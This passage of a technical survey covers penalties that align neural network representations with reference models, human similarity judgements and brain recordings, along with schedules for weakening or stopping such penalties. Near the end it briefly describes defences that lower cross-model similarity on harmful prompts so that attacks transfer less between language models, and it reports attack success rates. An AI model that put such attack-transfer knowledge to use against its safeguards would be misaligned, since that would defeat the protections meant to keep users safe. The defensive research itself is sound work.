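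Gong and colleagues also put the new encoder into LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP to answer questions about images. They did not retrain the language model, but its average score rose by 0.4 points with one version of CLIP and 0.8 with another. If the encoder's features had moved far from the original's, the language model would have needed retraining.

### Can the explanation predict what will help?

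CLIP and DINOv2 fit the explanation because each has structure that the other lacks, but missing structure is easy to identify after an experiment has succeeded. The explanation is useful only if it can predict which reference will help, and this requires a measure of the right kind of structure. LDS predicted which references would help image generators but failed to do so for robot policies, so no single measure works for every task.

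The comparison must also account for what the student would learn by itself. In one run with DINOv2 as the reference, SmolVLA's BSM rose from 0.46 to 0.56 within 5,000 steps, passing DINOv2's score of 0.51. A student can therefore soon overtake a reference that scored higher at the start, which is why some methods stop the alignment early.

Based on their findings, Zhang and colleagues recommend preferring a reference whose BSM is clearly higher than the student's, and they applied this rule to SmolVLA. The rule favours DINOv2, with a BSM of 0.51, over VGGT, with 0.41. DINOv2 helped more, raising average success in simulation by 4.3 points, or 4.6 when they stopped the alignment early. VGGT also raised it by 1.4 points, even though its BSM was lower than the student's.

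On a real two-armed robot, the policy aligned with DINOv2 succeeded in 22 of 60 trials, the policy without a reference in 18, and the policy aligned with VGGT in 12. This order is consistent with the rule, but the four-trial difference between the first two could easily be due to chance.

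## What happens when the reference comes from human judgements or brain recordings?

When the reference comes from human judgements or brain recordings, researchers have to build it from scarce and noisy data. A frozen network, by contrast, can supply a target for every training input, and the target stays the same when an input is repeated.

Most of the work on vision uses THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people who picked the odd one out of three photographs. It covers only 1,854 photographs, one for each kind of object, while ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. The choices cover less than 0.5% of the roughly 1.06 billion triplets these photographs can form. People also disagree, with one person's choice matching the majority's only about two thirds of the time, compared with one third for guessing.

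Brain recordings are scarcer still. In one dataset used with language models, each participant read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel in a scanner, which produced 1,211 images of brain activity. Each image spans about four words, and the scanner measures a blood response that peaks about six seconds after a word appears. Recordings from animals are noisy too. *Monkey upload*, which aligns vision models with the visual system of macaques, warns that slight changes in a picture alter the activity of V1, an early visual area. Even so, most earlier projects that used V1 as the reference reported models that were more robust to corrupted images.

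### Fitting judgements without losing local structure

Early work left the network unchanged and only reweighted its features. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) predicted human similarity ratings as $FWF^\top$, where each row of $F$ holds a network's features for one image and $W$ holds learned weights. Better classifiers did not remove the need for such corrections. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger ImageNet models classified more accurately but did not consistently agree more with people about which image in a set was the odd one out.

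A correction can damage the representations, however. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, fitted a full matrix $W$ to the THINGS choices and compared two ways of restraining it:

$$\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda\min_\alpha\lVert W-\alpha I\rVert_F^2$$

THINGS triplets are random, so a typical one might contain a dog, a sofa and a banana, and the choice depends mostly on broad categories. A feature that separates dog breeds therefore hardly affects the fit. The left-hand penalty shrinks such a feature toward zero, while the right-hand one leaves it at the common scale $\alpha$. The share of ImageNet validation images that kept the same nearest neighbour was 12.2% with the left-hand penalty and 73.7% with the right-hand one.

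The final method, gLocal, raised this to 76.3% by adding a loss that keeps each ImageNet image's soft neighbour probabilities close to the original ones. It agreed with people only marginally less than the naive fit. gLocal also made the features considerably better for learning from a few examples and for detecting anomalies, while the naive fit made them worse for both.

Other researchers fine-tuned the network itself on finer visual comparisons. DreamSim, a similarity measure from 2023, was trained on NIGHTS, a dataset of about 20,000 triplets that *Beginning with You* (2025) also uses. Each triplet has a reference image, two variations and a human choice of the closer variation. The loss falls to zero once the preferred variation is closer by a margin of 0.05, so the network does not have to reproduce exact distances. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from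 the Brain* (2025), Sundaram and colleagues showed in 2024 that models aligned in this way were better at counting objects, segmenting images and finding a particular object in other images.

### AligNet

Fine-tuning a whole network on THINGS works badly. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that large vision models quickly overfit to its few images and forget earlier skills. AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025, instead uses the human choices to correct one large model, and then uses that model as the reference for others:

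1. The researchers estimate how likely people are to make each of the three possible choices in a THINGS triplet, using a statistical model of the human data.
2. They fit a linear map plus a shift to the image vectors of SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on images and text, so that its similarities reproduce those probabilities. They keep the map close to a scaled identity, as in the 2023 work. Agreement with human choices rises from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a limit of about 66.7% set by human disagreement.
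3. They run the corrected model on ImageNet and group the images into clusters. They then form 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and record the corrected model's similarities.
4. They fine-tune each student on these triplets with the KL triplet loss described earlier, plus an L2-SP penalty on changes to its weights.

The last step trains the student to match the corrected model, with no separate task loss, and a weight penalty preserves what the student learned earlier.

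The students were vision transformers. ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L had been trained to classify ImageNet images, CapPa to write captions, DINOv1 and DINOv2 on images alone, and a smaller SigLIP on images and text. To test them beyond THINGS, the researchers collected Levels, a new set of odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Its "broad" triplets contain images from three different categories, and its "fine" triplets contain three images from one category.

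Each cell gives the percentage agreement with human choices for the original student, a student fine-tuned on SigLIP-So400m without the human correction, and the AligNet student.

| Student | THINGS | Levels, broad | Levels, fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 39.3 / 50.0 / 59.4 | 40.1 / 58.8 / 67.1 | 51.3 / 58.8 / 58.9 |
| ViT-B | 34.9 / 47.5 / 60.5 | 36.1 / 56.2 / 67.7 | 46.0 / 57.0 / 60.0 |
| ViT-L | 34.8 / 49.3 / 60.8 | 35.5 / 57.8 / 68.6 | 40.8 / 57.5 / 59.5 |
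| CapPa | 40.6 / 47.0 / 62.1 | 43.0 / 53.6 / 66.1 | 49.4 / 57.2 / 60.2 |
| DINOv1 | 46.8 / 47.9 / 60.6 | 52.4 / 55.9 / 65.7 | 62.9 / 59.8 / 62.9 |
| DINOv2 | 51.2 / 49.5 / 62.1 | 57.4 / 49.4 / 68.6 | 57.7 / 55.3 / 62.2 |
| SigLIP | 43.2 / 46.4 / 62.5 | 46.9 / 51.7 / 68.5 | 53.4 / 57.4 / 60.9 |

The human correction helps most on broad comparisons, where it adds 8 to 19 points over the uncorrected reference. On fine comparisons it adds at most 7 points, and almost nothing for ViT-S. This fits the THINGS data, which mostly concern broad categories. DINOv1 agreed with people on fine comparisons as often after AligNet as before.

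The students exceed the human agreement rate of 61.9% on broad triplets. The comparison favours them because the human rate measures how often one person's answer matches the majority of four others, while a student only has to predict the majority.

### Effects on other vision tasks

Muttenthaler and colleagues also froze the AligNet students and trained linear classifiers on their features. With one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. With ten examples per class, the average gain increased with ViT size, from 2.4 points for ViT-S to 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L.

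Every model improved on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. The average gain was 5.6 points, and the largest was 9.5, for CapPa. Every model also improved on the four BREEDS benchmarks, which train a classifier on some members of a category, such as Dalmatians, and test it on others, such as poodles. The BREEDS gains may be somewhat inflated, because one of the test sets appears to include ImageNet training images that AligNet also used, without labels, to build its triplets. That test set has 167,592 images, more than ImageNet's validation and test sets combined.

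One-shot accuracy did not improve in the other 8 of the 40 combinations. The SigLIP students lost a little accuracy on blurred or noisy images (ImageNet-C) and on drawings and sculptures (ImageNet-R). For SigLIP2, a stronger successor, the effect on unusual versions of ImageNet was negligible or harmful. DINOv1 became less than one percentage point worse at predicting which distorted image patches people find similar.

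Much of AligNet's practical gain comes from the reference model rather than the human data, so it is partly another case of transfer from a strong external model. Students trained with SigLIP-So400m as the reference, without the human correction, kept a large part of the improvement in one-shot accuracy. The correction improved accuracy further in 80 of 110 combinations, a small but statistically significant advantage.

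One result suggests a larger human contribution. SigLIP-So400m improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks after fine-tuning on similarities generated by its own corrected version. It had no stronger model to learn from, though the extra training on ImageNet images could also have helped.

Training on human-like similarities does not replace ordinary training. A ViT-B trained from random weights on AligNet triplets alone did nearly as well as the other student models on THINGS and two of the BREEDS benchmarks. But its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP of the same size.

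It is less clear why AligNet works when direct fine-tuning on THINGS fails. In tests with DINOv1 and SigLIP, direct fine-tuning lowered one-shot accuracy under almost every setting and predicted THINGS choices less well than AligNet did. The small number of images in THINGS may not fully explain this, since AligNet kept most of its benefit with a hundredth of its usual images, or about 13,000. The choice of triplets probably matters as well, since students trained on random ImageNet triplets did much worse than those trained on triplets built from clusters. Another possible reason is that AligNet trains on probabilities, while the THINGS data contain only single choices.

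### Later checks on human-aligned vision models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet models with their original versions. Agreement with human triplet choices rose from 48.0% to 57.9%. The models also predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, more accurately, with the average correlation rising from 0.352 to 0.404. AligNet uses no brain data, so the improvement in predicting brain activity suggests that it captures more than how people behave in one particular task.

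Human judgements may not be necessary for much of the improvement, though. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained networks only to sort images into a few very broad classes. These networks' image similarities matched the THINGS judgements better than those of any other network compared, including a 1,000-class classifier, DINO and CLIP. If THINGS choices mostly reflect broad categories, training on broad labels can produce much of the same structure.

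A fixed geometry also cannot capture every judgement, because people's judgements change with context. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026), a model with fixed similarities picked a dog as the odd one out of a triplet that included a canoe, while people who also saw a picture of a deer picked the canoe. Letting similarity depend on the context image improved predictions for both AligNet and ordinary models.

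An average reference also hides differences between people. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) adapts DreamSim to each of eight people, using their judgements of 100 images. It then fine-tunes a brain encoding model, which predicts brain activity, to match either the personal or the general version of DreamSim, using a frozen copy of the encoding model to limit changes to its predictions.

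### Training language models toward and away from brain recordings

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) directly changed models' similarity to the brain to test whether it helps them or merely accompanies good performance. Studies that compare existing models cannot show this. The experiments used BERT, GPT-2 small and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. The brain scans came from eight people who had read the Harry Potter chapter and six others who had read 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling programme. Each of those six provided 4,028 brain images.

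The training objective was

$$0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{language}}+10\,\mathcal L_{\text{brain}}$$

The language term is the model's usual error in predicting words in the story. For the brain term, a small added network (the "head") predicts the activity of brain regions that process language, and the loss is the negative squared correlation between prediction and recording. Merlin and Toneva trained three versions of each model:

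- **Misaligned.** The head learns to predict the recordings, but the program reverses the sign of the gradient before it reaches the language model. The model therefore learns to remove whatever the head could use.
- **Control.** The training is identical, but the brain images are shuffled so that they no longer correspond to the text.
- **Brain-tuned.** The gradient is not reversed, and the loss is the negative correlation, so the model learns to make the recordings easier to predict.

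The comparison between the misaligned model and the control included only participants who met two conditions. The misaligned model had to predict their recordings significantly worse than the control did, and the two models could not differ significantly in predicting words in unseen parts of the story. For BERT and Harry Potter, six of the eight participants met both conditions. A non-significant difference could still be real, so this procedure does not guarantee that the models are equally good at language modelling.

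The Holmes benchmark measured linguistic competence using more than 200 datasets covering syntax, semantics, morphology, reasoning and discourse. Each dataset tests whether a simple classifier can predict a linguistic property, such as whether "the cucumber were hurled" is grammatical, from the model's representations. A model counts as better on a dataset only if its advantage is statistically significant over six random seeds.

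| Model and text | Control beat misaligned model | Areas with a significant difference | Brain-tuned beat original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Harry Potter | yes (p < 0.001) | all five | no significant gain |
| BERT, Moth | yes (p < 0.01) | syntax, semantics | yes (p < 0.05) |
| GPT-2, Harry Potter | not quite (p = 0.055) | none | only on discourse |
| GPT-2, Moth | no consistent difference | none | yes (p < 0.001) |
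| Llama, Harry Potter | yes (p < 0.001) | syntax, semantics | yes (p < 0.001) |
| Llama, Moth | yes (p < 0.001) | syntax, morphology | yes (p < 0.01) |

The result was weakest for GPT-2 on the Moth stories, where the training significantly reduced brain similarity for only three of the six participants. Averaged over all six combinations, the control beat the misaligned model overall, but not significantly in any single area of language. The brain-tuned model beat the control in all six combinations.

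Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the information useful for predicting brain activity overlaps with the information useful for language tasks. Recordings from people reading a story depend on the meaning and grammar of its words, so removing whatever in the model predicts them should also remove some meaning and grammar. The control, which uses shuffled recordings, does not rule this out, because those recordings bear no relation to the text and leave little for the reversed gradient to remove. A stronger control would remove the information that predicts a target unrelated to the brain but equally predictable.

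The brain-tuned results avoid this problem because brain-tuning adds information instead of removing it. The comparison with the original model is the more demanding one, and it favoured the brain-tuned model overall in four of the six combinations. However, the win rates count how often one model is better, not by how much, so they do not show whether the gains are large enough to matter in practice.

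### Does a better fit identify a more human-like model?

Most of these studies fit a map between the network and the human data before measuring their similarity. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, argue that this can make quite different models look equally human-like. When they fitted a full matrix to the THINGS choices for each of 20 vision models, several came close to the limit set by human disagreement, and none was significantly better than all the others.

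They then ran simulations in which they knew which model had generated the choices. They adjusted the randomness of one fitted model to match the variability of human answers and used it to generate artificial choices. They then fitted all 20 models, including that one, to these choices from scratch. If the method can identify the right model, the one that generated the choices should predict new choices best.

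With a few thousand triplets, the model that had generated the data ranked first less than 20% of the time (chance was 5%). With 100,000 triplets it ranked first less than half the time, and with 4.2 million still less than 80%. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights did not help. The errors were also systematic, with one version of CLIP repeatedly ranking first on data that other models had generated. Models whose geometry changed most during fitting were the hardest to identify, which suggests that the matrix overwrites the differences the comparison is meant to detect.

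A less flexible map makes the right model easier to identify but predicts human choices less well. Avitan and Golan suggest testing models on images chosen to make them disagree, restricting the map, or building human-like structure into the models so that they need less fitting. Even if simulations always recovered the right model, that would not be enough, because human choices come from a brain, which is not among the candidates. Avitan and Golan tested only behavioural data, so the size of the problem for brain recordings is unknown.

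The objection applies directly to AligNet's reference model. SigLIP-So400m reached 61.7% on THINGS only after the linear correction, so the score isn't evidence that its original representations resembled human ones. The objection applies less to the student models, whose agreement with people on Levels was measured without fitting another map. The students got better at predicting new human choices, and their gains on classification tasks don't depend on which model is most human-like.

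But AligNet training also narrows the range of the students' scores on THINGS from 16 points to 3. The later scores therefore give little evidence about which architecture or earlier training is closest to human vision.

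## How strong should the penalty be, and when should it stop?

Researchers have to set the penalty weight λ and decide whether it should change during training. The effect of λ depends on how large the gradients of the task loss and the alignment loss are, and on whether they point in the same direction.

### Gradient conflict

Write $g_T$ for the gradient of the task loss and $g_A$ for the gradient of the alignment penalty, both with respect to the student's weights. A small gradient descent step of size $\eta$ changes the task loss by approximately

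$$-\eta\left(\lVert g_T\rVert^2+\lambda\,g_T\cdot g_A\right)=-\eta\,\lVert g_T\rVert\left(\lVert g_T\rVert+\lambda\,c\,\lVert g_A\rVert\right)$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. If $c$ is positive, the penalty's share of the step also lowers the task loss. If $c$ is negative, the two losses conflict, and the whole step raises the task loss once λ exceeds $\lVert g_T\rVert/(|c|\,\lVert g_A\rVert)$.

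Suppose, for example, that the student has two weights, with $g_T=(2,0)$ and $g_A=(-1,2)$, so that $c\approx-0.45$. With a step size of 0.1, the changes are:

| λ | Combined gradient | Change in task loss | Change in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 6) | +0.2 | −1.3 |

The threshold, here 2, depends on the lengths of the gradients. In *RouteREPA*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator whose task loss was about a tenth of the usual size, so they lowered λ from the usual 0.5 to 0.05.

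In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) proposed using the cosine similarity between the gradients of the main loss and an added loss to detect when the added loss stops helping the main task and starts to hurt it.

### HASTE

In May 2025, Wang, Zhao and colleagues used this signal in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* to study REPA, the penalty that matches an image generator's features to those of DINOv2. They had found that removing the penalty after 400,000 steps gave better images than keeping it, while removing it after 100,000 steps gave worse ones. They measured the cosine between the two gradients in the generator's eighth block, using 960 images. In the table, $t$ is the noise level, so $t=0.02$ is an almost clean image.

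| Training steps | t = 0.02 | t = 0.06 | t = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 200,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 300,000 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| 400,000 | −0.12 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| 500,000 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 600,000 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 4,000,000 | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.49 |

Wang and colleagues describe three phases: the gradients agree at first, are nearly perpendicular between 200,000 and 400,000 steps, and then conflict. At 400,000 steps, they conflict only at the lowest noise levels. The overall trend is clear, but the cosines are small and change sign several times before the last row. By the formula above, when the cosine is −0.12, a step harms the task only if the weighted penalty gradient is more than eight times as long as the task gradient, whereas at −0.49 it needs to be only about twice as long.

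A small cosine between two gradients can still matter if it persists over many training steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), small networks acquired a trait from their teacher as a by-product of distillation, although the distillation and trait gradients were only slightly aligned. Removing the shared component at each step largely suppressed the transfer.

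Wang and colleagues' method, HASTE, makes two changes to REPA. One is to remove the penalty completely partway through training, either at a fixed step or when the cosine becomes low. The reported runs used fixed steps, 100,000 for the smallest model and 250,000 for the larger ones, although the cosine helped the researchers choose 250,000.

The other change adds a second penalty, the cross-entropy between DINOv2's attention maps and those in four of the generator's middle blocks. This constrains which other patches each patch draws information from, whereas feature matching constrains what the patch's vector contains. The table gives the largest generator's FID without guidance (lower is better).

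| Penalty | After 200,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 14.8 |
| Features (REPA) | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Attention | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| Both | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| Both, removed at 250,000 | 9.9 | 5.3 |

The two penalties together worked best early on, but by 500,000 steps they were worse than REPA alone unless the researchers removed them. The size of the benefit of removing them is uncertain, because the ranking depends on the checkpoint. At 400,000 steps, the run that kept both penalties had an FID of 5.5 and the run that dropped them had 7.3. At 500,000 steps, the figures were 8.1 and 5.3.

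HASTE's best-known result is a 28-fold speed-up. It reached an FID of 8.4 in 250,000 steps, about the level that the same generator reaches in 7 million steps without a penalty. But the penalty only ended at step 250,000, so this result supports alignment but does not show that stopping it helps. A fairer measure of the whole method is its result with guidance, which matched REPA's best FID of 1.42 in 2.5 million steps, when REPA needed 4 million.

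### Why a helpful reference can become a hindrance

A penalty that helps early in training can hurt later, as an example with a single weight $w$ shows. Let the task loss be $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and the penalty be $\tfrac12w^2$, weighted by λ, so the task optimum is 1 and the reference is 0. If the student starts at −1, both terms increase $w$, and the penalty speeds up learning. Once $w$ passes 0, the penalty pulls it back towards 0. With a constant λ, training ends at $w=1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 2/3 for λ = 0.5. Removing the penalty lets $w$ continue to 1.

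Wang and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 is on the way to a good generator in this sense. It learned to recognise images, so its features capture the overall layout but discard much of the fine detail that a generator must eventually produce. In support of this, they found that the early benefit of the penalty was almost the same when they gave DINOv2 blurred images. The conflict also appeared first at low noise levels, where the generator fills in texture. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a survey, gives a similar account and adds that the conflict is stronger in generators that produce pixels directly instead of a compressed image.

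However, a negative cosine late in training does not prove that the penalty is harmful. At the minimum of the sum of the two losses, $g_T=-\lambda g_A$, so the gradients point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. This happens with any constant penalty whose optimum differs from the task's. The penalty then keeps the student from reaching the lowest training loss on the task, which may or may not improve its performance on new data.

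When the reference is an earlier copy of the student, the penalty is meant to conflict with the task loss. The penalty starts at its minimum, so to leading order the first step on the task loss can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The cosine between the task and penalty gradients is therefore zero or negative almost from the start. A rule that dropped the penalty whenever this cosine became negative would drop it as soon as it began to work, so such a rule suits penalties that transfer structure rather than preserve it.

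### Testing when to stop

*What Visual Generators Need from Teachers* compares several schedules in one setting, a smaller generator trained for 400,000 steps.

| Schedule | Penalty reaches zero at | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Constant λ | never | 20.40 |
| Abrupt stop | 250,000 | 18.83 |
| Gradual reduction at a preset time | 250,000 | 17.85 |
| Gradual reduction when the mismatch levels off | 154,000 | 18.02 |

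Stopping the penalty improved FID by 1.57, just above the 1.5 that the researchers treat as a reliable difference between single runs. The two gradual schedules brought further gains, but they also gave more weight to poorly matched patches, so those gains may not come from the schedule. Measuring the mismatch to decide when to stop gave no better final result than a well-chosen preset time, but it did not require knowing that time in advance.

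After the penalty ended, the student kept much of what it had learned. *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers* measured the share of the information added by DINOv2's last layer that the student lacked. Alignment reduced this share from 0.92 to 0.44 by step 200,000. The penalty stopped abruptly at step 250,000, and by step 400,000 the share had risen only to 0.64.

For robot policies, Zhang and colleagues proposed a different stopping rule, BAVA, in November 2026. BAVA measures the student's behavioural structure (BSM) on held-out demonstrations every 5,000 steps and removes the penalty once the student's BSM is above the reference's and has stopped rising. When they aligned the policy SmolVLA with DINOv2, SmolVLA's BSM had passed DINOv2's by step 5,000 and was no higher at step 10,000, so BAVA removed the penalty at step 10,000, a third of the way through training. The table gives success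 rates in percent.

| Alignment | Familiar scenes | Perturbed scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 8.8 | 31.6 |
| All 30,000 steps | 60.6 | 11.1 | 35.9 |
| First 10,000 steps | 59.1 | 13.3 | 36.2 |

A third of the alignment budget gave the same average success as continuous alignment. With 800 trials per cell, the differences between the two aligned policies are small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues did not try other stopping times for SmolVLA, so the experiment is better evidence for stopping early than for using BSM to choose when to stop.

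Early stopping does not always help. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* studies single-step image generators that first learn to reconstruct real images from heavily corrupted versions. The researchers aligned features with DINOv2's during this stage. The distance between generated and real images, averaged over six feature spaces, was 17.7 without alignment, and 15.9, 15.5 and 14.8 when alignment lasted for a quarter, half and all of the stage. They suggest that the reference stays useful because every input in this stage is 80% noise. This fits the finding of Wang and colleagues that conflict appears first at low noise.

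### Other schedules

The idea of weakening a teacher's influence over time predates REPA. *Channel Distillation* (2020) cites earlier evidence that distillation helps at first but later inhibits learning. Its method reduces the distillation weight by a constant factor at regular intervals, because stopping abruptly seemed too harsh.

*Learning Diffusion Models with Flexible Representation Guidance* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces REED, a method that keeps the alignment weight constant and raises the weight of the task loss from zero to its full value over the first 50,000 steps. Training therefore emphasises features first and image generation later. With a generator of the same size, REED reached an FID of 19.5 after 400,000 steps, compared with 24.4 for REPA. REED also used a second reference model, so the schedule may account for only part of the gain.

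Researchers have also varied the layer and noise levels at which the penalty acts. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026) moves the penalty from layer 13 to layer 9 during the first 50,000 steps, based on measurements of where the network finishes its early processing. Moving it in the opposite direction was significantly worse, so the benefit depended on the direction of the move. *Stable Velocity* (2026) applies the penalty only at noise levels where a trained generator can match the reference well.

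Developers often set these schedules by judgement. In *Motif-Video 2B*, the developers chose a λ between 0.1 and 0.5 by watching the training loss and inspecting videos, and they turned the penalty off completely when the resolution increased. *CoVA* (2026) also turns the penalty off after a set step.

### Separating the features

Another option is to give each loss its own version of the features, so that one set doesn't have to serve both. Tan and colleagues did this in November 2026 for JiT, a generator that works directly on pixels. Ordinary REPA improved JiT's images but made it harder to reconstruct pixels from the aligned layer. The same penalty did not make reconstruction harder in a version of JiT that generates compressed images.

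RouteREPA computes a number between 0 and 1 for each channel (one coordinate of the activation vectors):

$$g=\sigma(W\bar h+b),\qquad h^{\text{gen}}=g\odot h,\qquad h^{\text{align}}=(1-g)\odot h$$

Here $h$ holds the activations, $\bar h$ is their average over the image's patches, and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. The network passes $h^{\text{gen}}$ to its next layer, and the alignment loss compares only $h^{\text{align}}$ with DINOv2. Both losses train $W$ and $b$. A channel can serve both purposes, but giving more of it to one leaves less for the other.

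After 200 epochs, the smallest JiT had an FID of 32.2 without a penalty, 27.5 with REPA and 24.2 with routing at the same layer. Routing at two layers lowered it to 22.2, while ordinary REPA at those two layers gave 27.0. The complementary split was important, since Tan and colleagues got 26.7 with two independent gates and 27.4 when they divided the features into perpendicular parts. Routing also lowered the FID of a generator of compressed images from 24.4 to 21.9. The gates shifted toward generation during training without a schedule, which is consistent with the student needing less alignment later.

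Separate output layers can have a similar effect. *Simple yet Effective Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation from Vision-Language Models via Dual-Head Optimization* (2025) reports that the cosine similarity between the task and distillation gradients was −0.39 to −0.45 in the body of an image classifier and −0.76 in its output layer. When each loss had its own output layer, the similarity in the body was close to zero or slightly positive.

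Lowering λ or stopping the penalty early can't make up for a target that is unrelated to the input. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* tested five kinds of constructed target for the stage in which one-step generators train on pure noise. All 17 configurations reduced recall, the share of the real images' variety that the generator covers, from 0.45 to between 0.15 and 0.25. Recall fell to this range even at λ = 0.05, and removing the penalty after 750 of 2,500 updates still left final recall at only 0.24.

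When the target is a random image of the same class, the model cannot predict from the input which image it will be. The prediction with the lowest average cosine loss is therefore the direction of the class's mean feature vector, so the penalty pulls every image of a class toward the same prototype. When the researchers instead aligned each corrupted image with its own clean original, the penalty helped in all 20 comparisons.

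### Removing conflict or limiting its cost

Gradient projection keeps the penalty but removes the part of its gradient that opposes the task:

$$g_A\leftarrow g_A-\frac{g_A\cdot g_T}{\lVert g_T\rVert^2}\,g_T\qquad\text{if } g_A\cdot g_T<0$$

In the two-weight example, $g_A$ becomes (0, 2). With λ = 3, the step now lowers the task loss by 0.4, as it would without a penalty, and still lowers the penalty by 1.0. *Drive-KD* (2026) uses this rule to train driving models with several teachers. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead gives priority to a loss that protects a language model's safety, and trims the task gradient so that it does not oppose that loss.

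Projection makes little difference when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) derives this for two training tasks and reports only marginal gains in practice. With a cosine of −0.12, as in HASTE at 400,000 steps, projection would change the penalty gradient by only 12% of its length.

A constraint replaces the choice of λ with a choice of how much loss or mismatch to accept. For example, training can minimise the mismatch $\mathcal A$ while keeping the task loss below a limit $\kappa$. The student then minimises $\mathcal A+\mu\,\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$, and after each step the program updates the multiplier:

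$$\mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\mu+\rho\,(\mathcal L_{\text{task}}-\kappa)\big)$$

where $\rho$ sets the speed of adjustment. The task counts for more while its loss is above the limit and for less when there is room to spare. *Position* (2025) argues for such constraints over fixed penalties in general. In one of its examples, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class, and none of the fixed weights tried landed on that target.

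*SAMBAR* (2026) uses a related method to help robot policies retain old skills, with a weight that keeps rising until the constraint holds. If no setting of the weights can satisfy the constraint, such a weight would grow without limit. *From Weights to Features* (2026) warns that training multipliers alongside the network is often unstable. Its method limits the drift $d$ of selected features in a language model to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and adds a cost $a\mu^2$ for large multipliers. The best multiplier can then be written down directly:

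$$\max_{\mu\ge0}\big[\mu(d-\varepsilon)-a\mu^2\big]=\frac{\max(0,\,d-\varepsilon)^2}{4a}$$

The result is an ordinary penalty that is zero while drift is within the tolerance and grows with the square of any drift beyond it. It is stable, but it no longer guarantees that drift stays within the tolerance.

Of these controls, stopping the penalty and gradually reducing it have the most direct evidence for representation penalties, nearly all of it from image generation. A limit on the task loss has the least direct evidence. The closest test is Huang and colleagues' search along flat directions. It undid any step that changed the outputs too much, but it also changed the direction of each step.

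### When the penalty pushes networks apart

The penalty's strength is harder to tune when the aim is to reduce similarity. *AnchorRep*, a defence from September 2026, lowers CKA on harmful prompts so that attacks developed on one language model are less likely to work on another. Lowering CKA alone stopped nearly all such attacks, but at the strength required, the model's answers to harmless prompts became incoherent. The same adapter weights process both kinds of prompt, so the representations of harmless prompts changed too.

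*AnchorRep* penalises movement away from the original activations, five times more strongly for harmless and borderline prompts than for harmful ones, and adds a KL penalty on the outputs. With these penalties, CKA for one pair of models fell by 0.63 on harmful prompts and changed by only 0.01 on harmless ones. Pushing CKA down on some prompts and up on others is a riskier way to separate them, because opposing objectives on shared weights can destabilise training.

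### What to measure during a run

The most direct way to test whether a penalty still helps is to train two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, one with the penalty and one without, and compare their task scores at several later points. A single comparison could mislead, as it would have in HASTE at 400,000 steps.

The comparison should include inputs unlike the training data. Zhang and colleagues aligned a robot policy with a 3D encoder. The policy looked better at 5,000 steps in familiar scenes but ended up less reliable in perturbed ones.

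Similarity to the reference should also be measured on held-out inputs, since a student can match the reference on its training batches without learning a geometry that generalises. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tracked held-out similarity and attack success rate at 20 checkpoints. Similarity rose from 0.06 to 0.24, while the attack success rate fell from 24.2% to 15.4%. Late in training, similarity fell back to 0.20 and the attack success rate rose to 17.8%. That rise is small compared with the reported uncertainty, but the training loss alone might not have revealed either reversal.

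The gradient cosine can help explain a change in these scores, but it is a poor guide to where a penalty will help. In 14 short runs with different pairs of layers, *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers* found that the benefit was smallest where the gradients agreed most, with rank correlations of −0.91, −0.93 and −0.49 at three checkpoints. Gradients can agree because the student would learn the same thing from the task loss alone. The cosine is also hard to interpret without the ratio $\lambda\lVert g_A\rVert/\lVert g_T\rVert$, since at a cosine of −0.1 a step still lowers the task loss unless this ratio exceeds 10.
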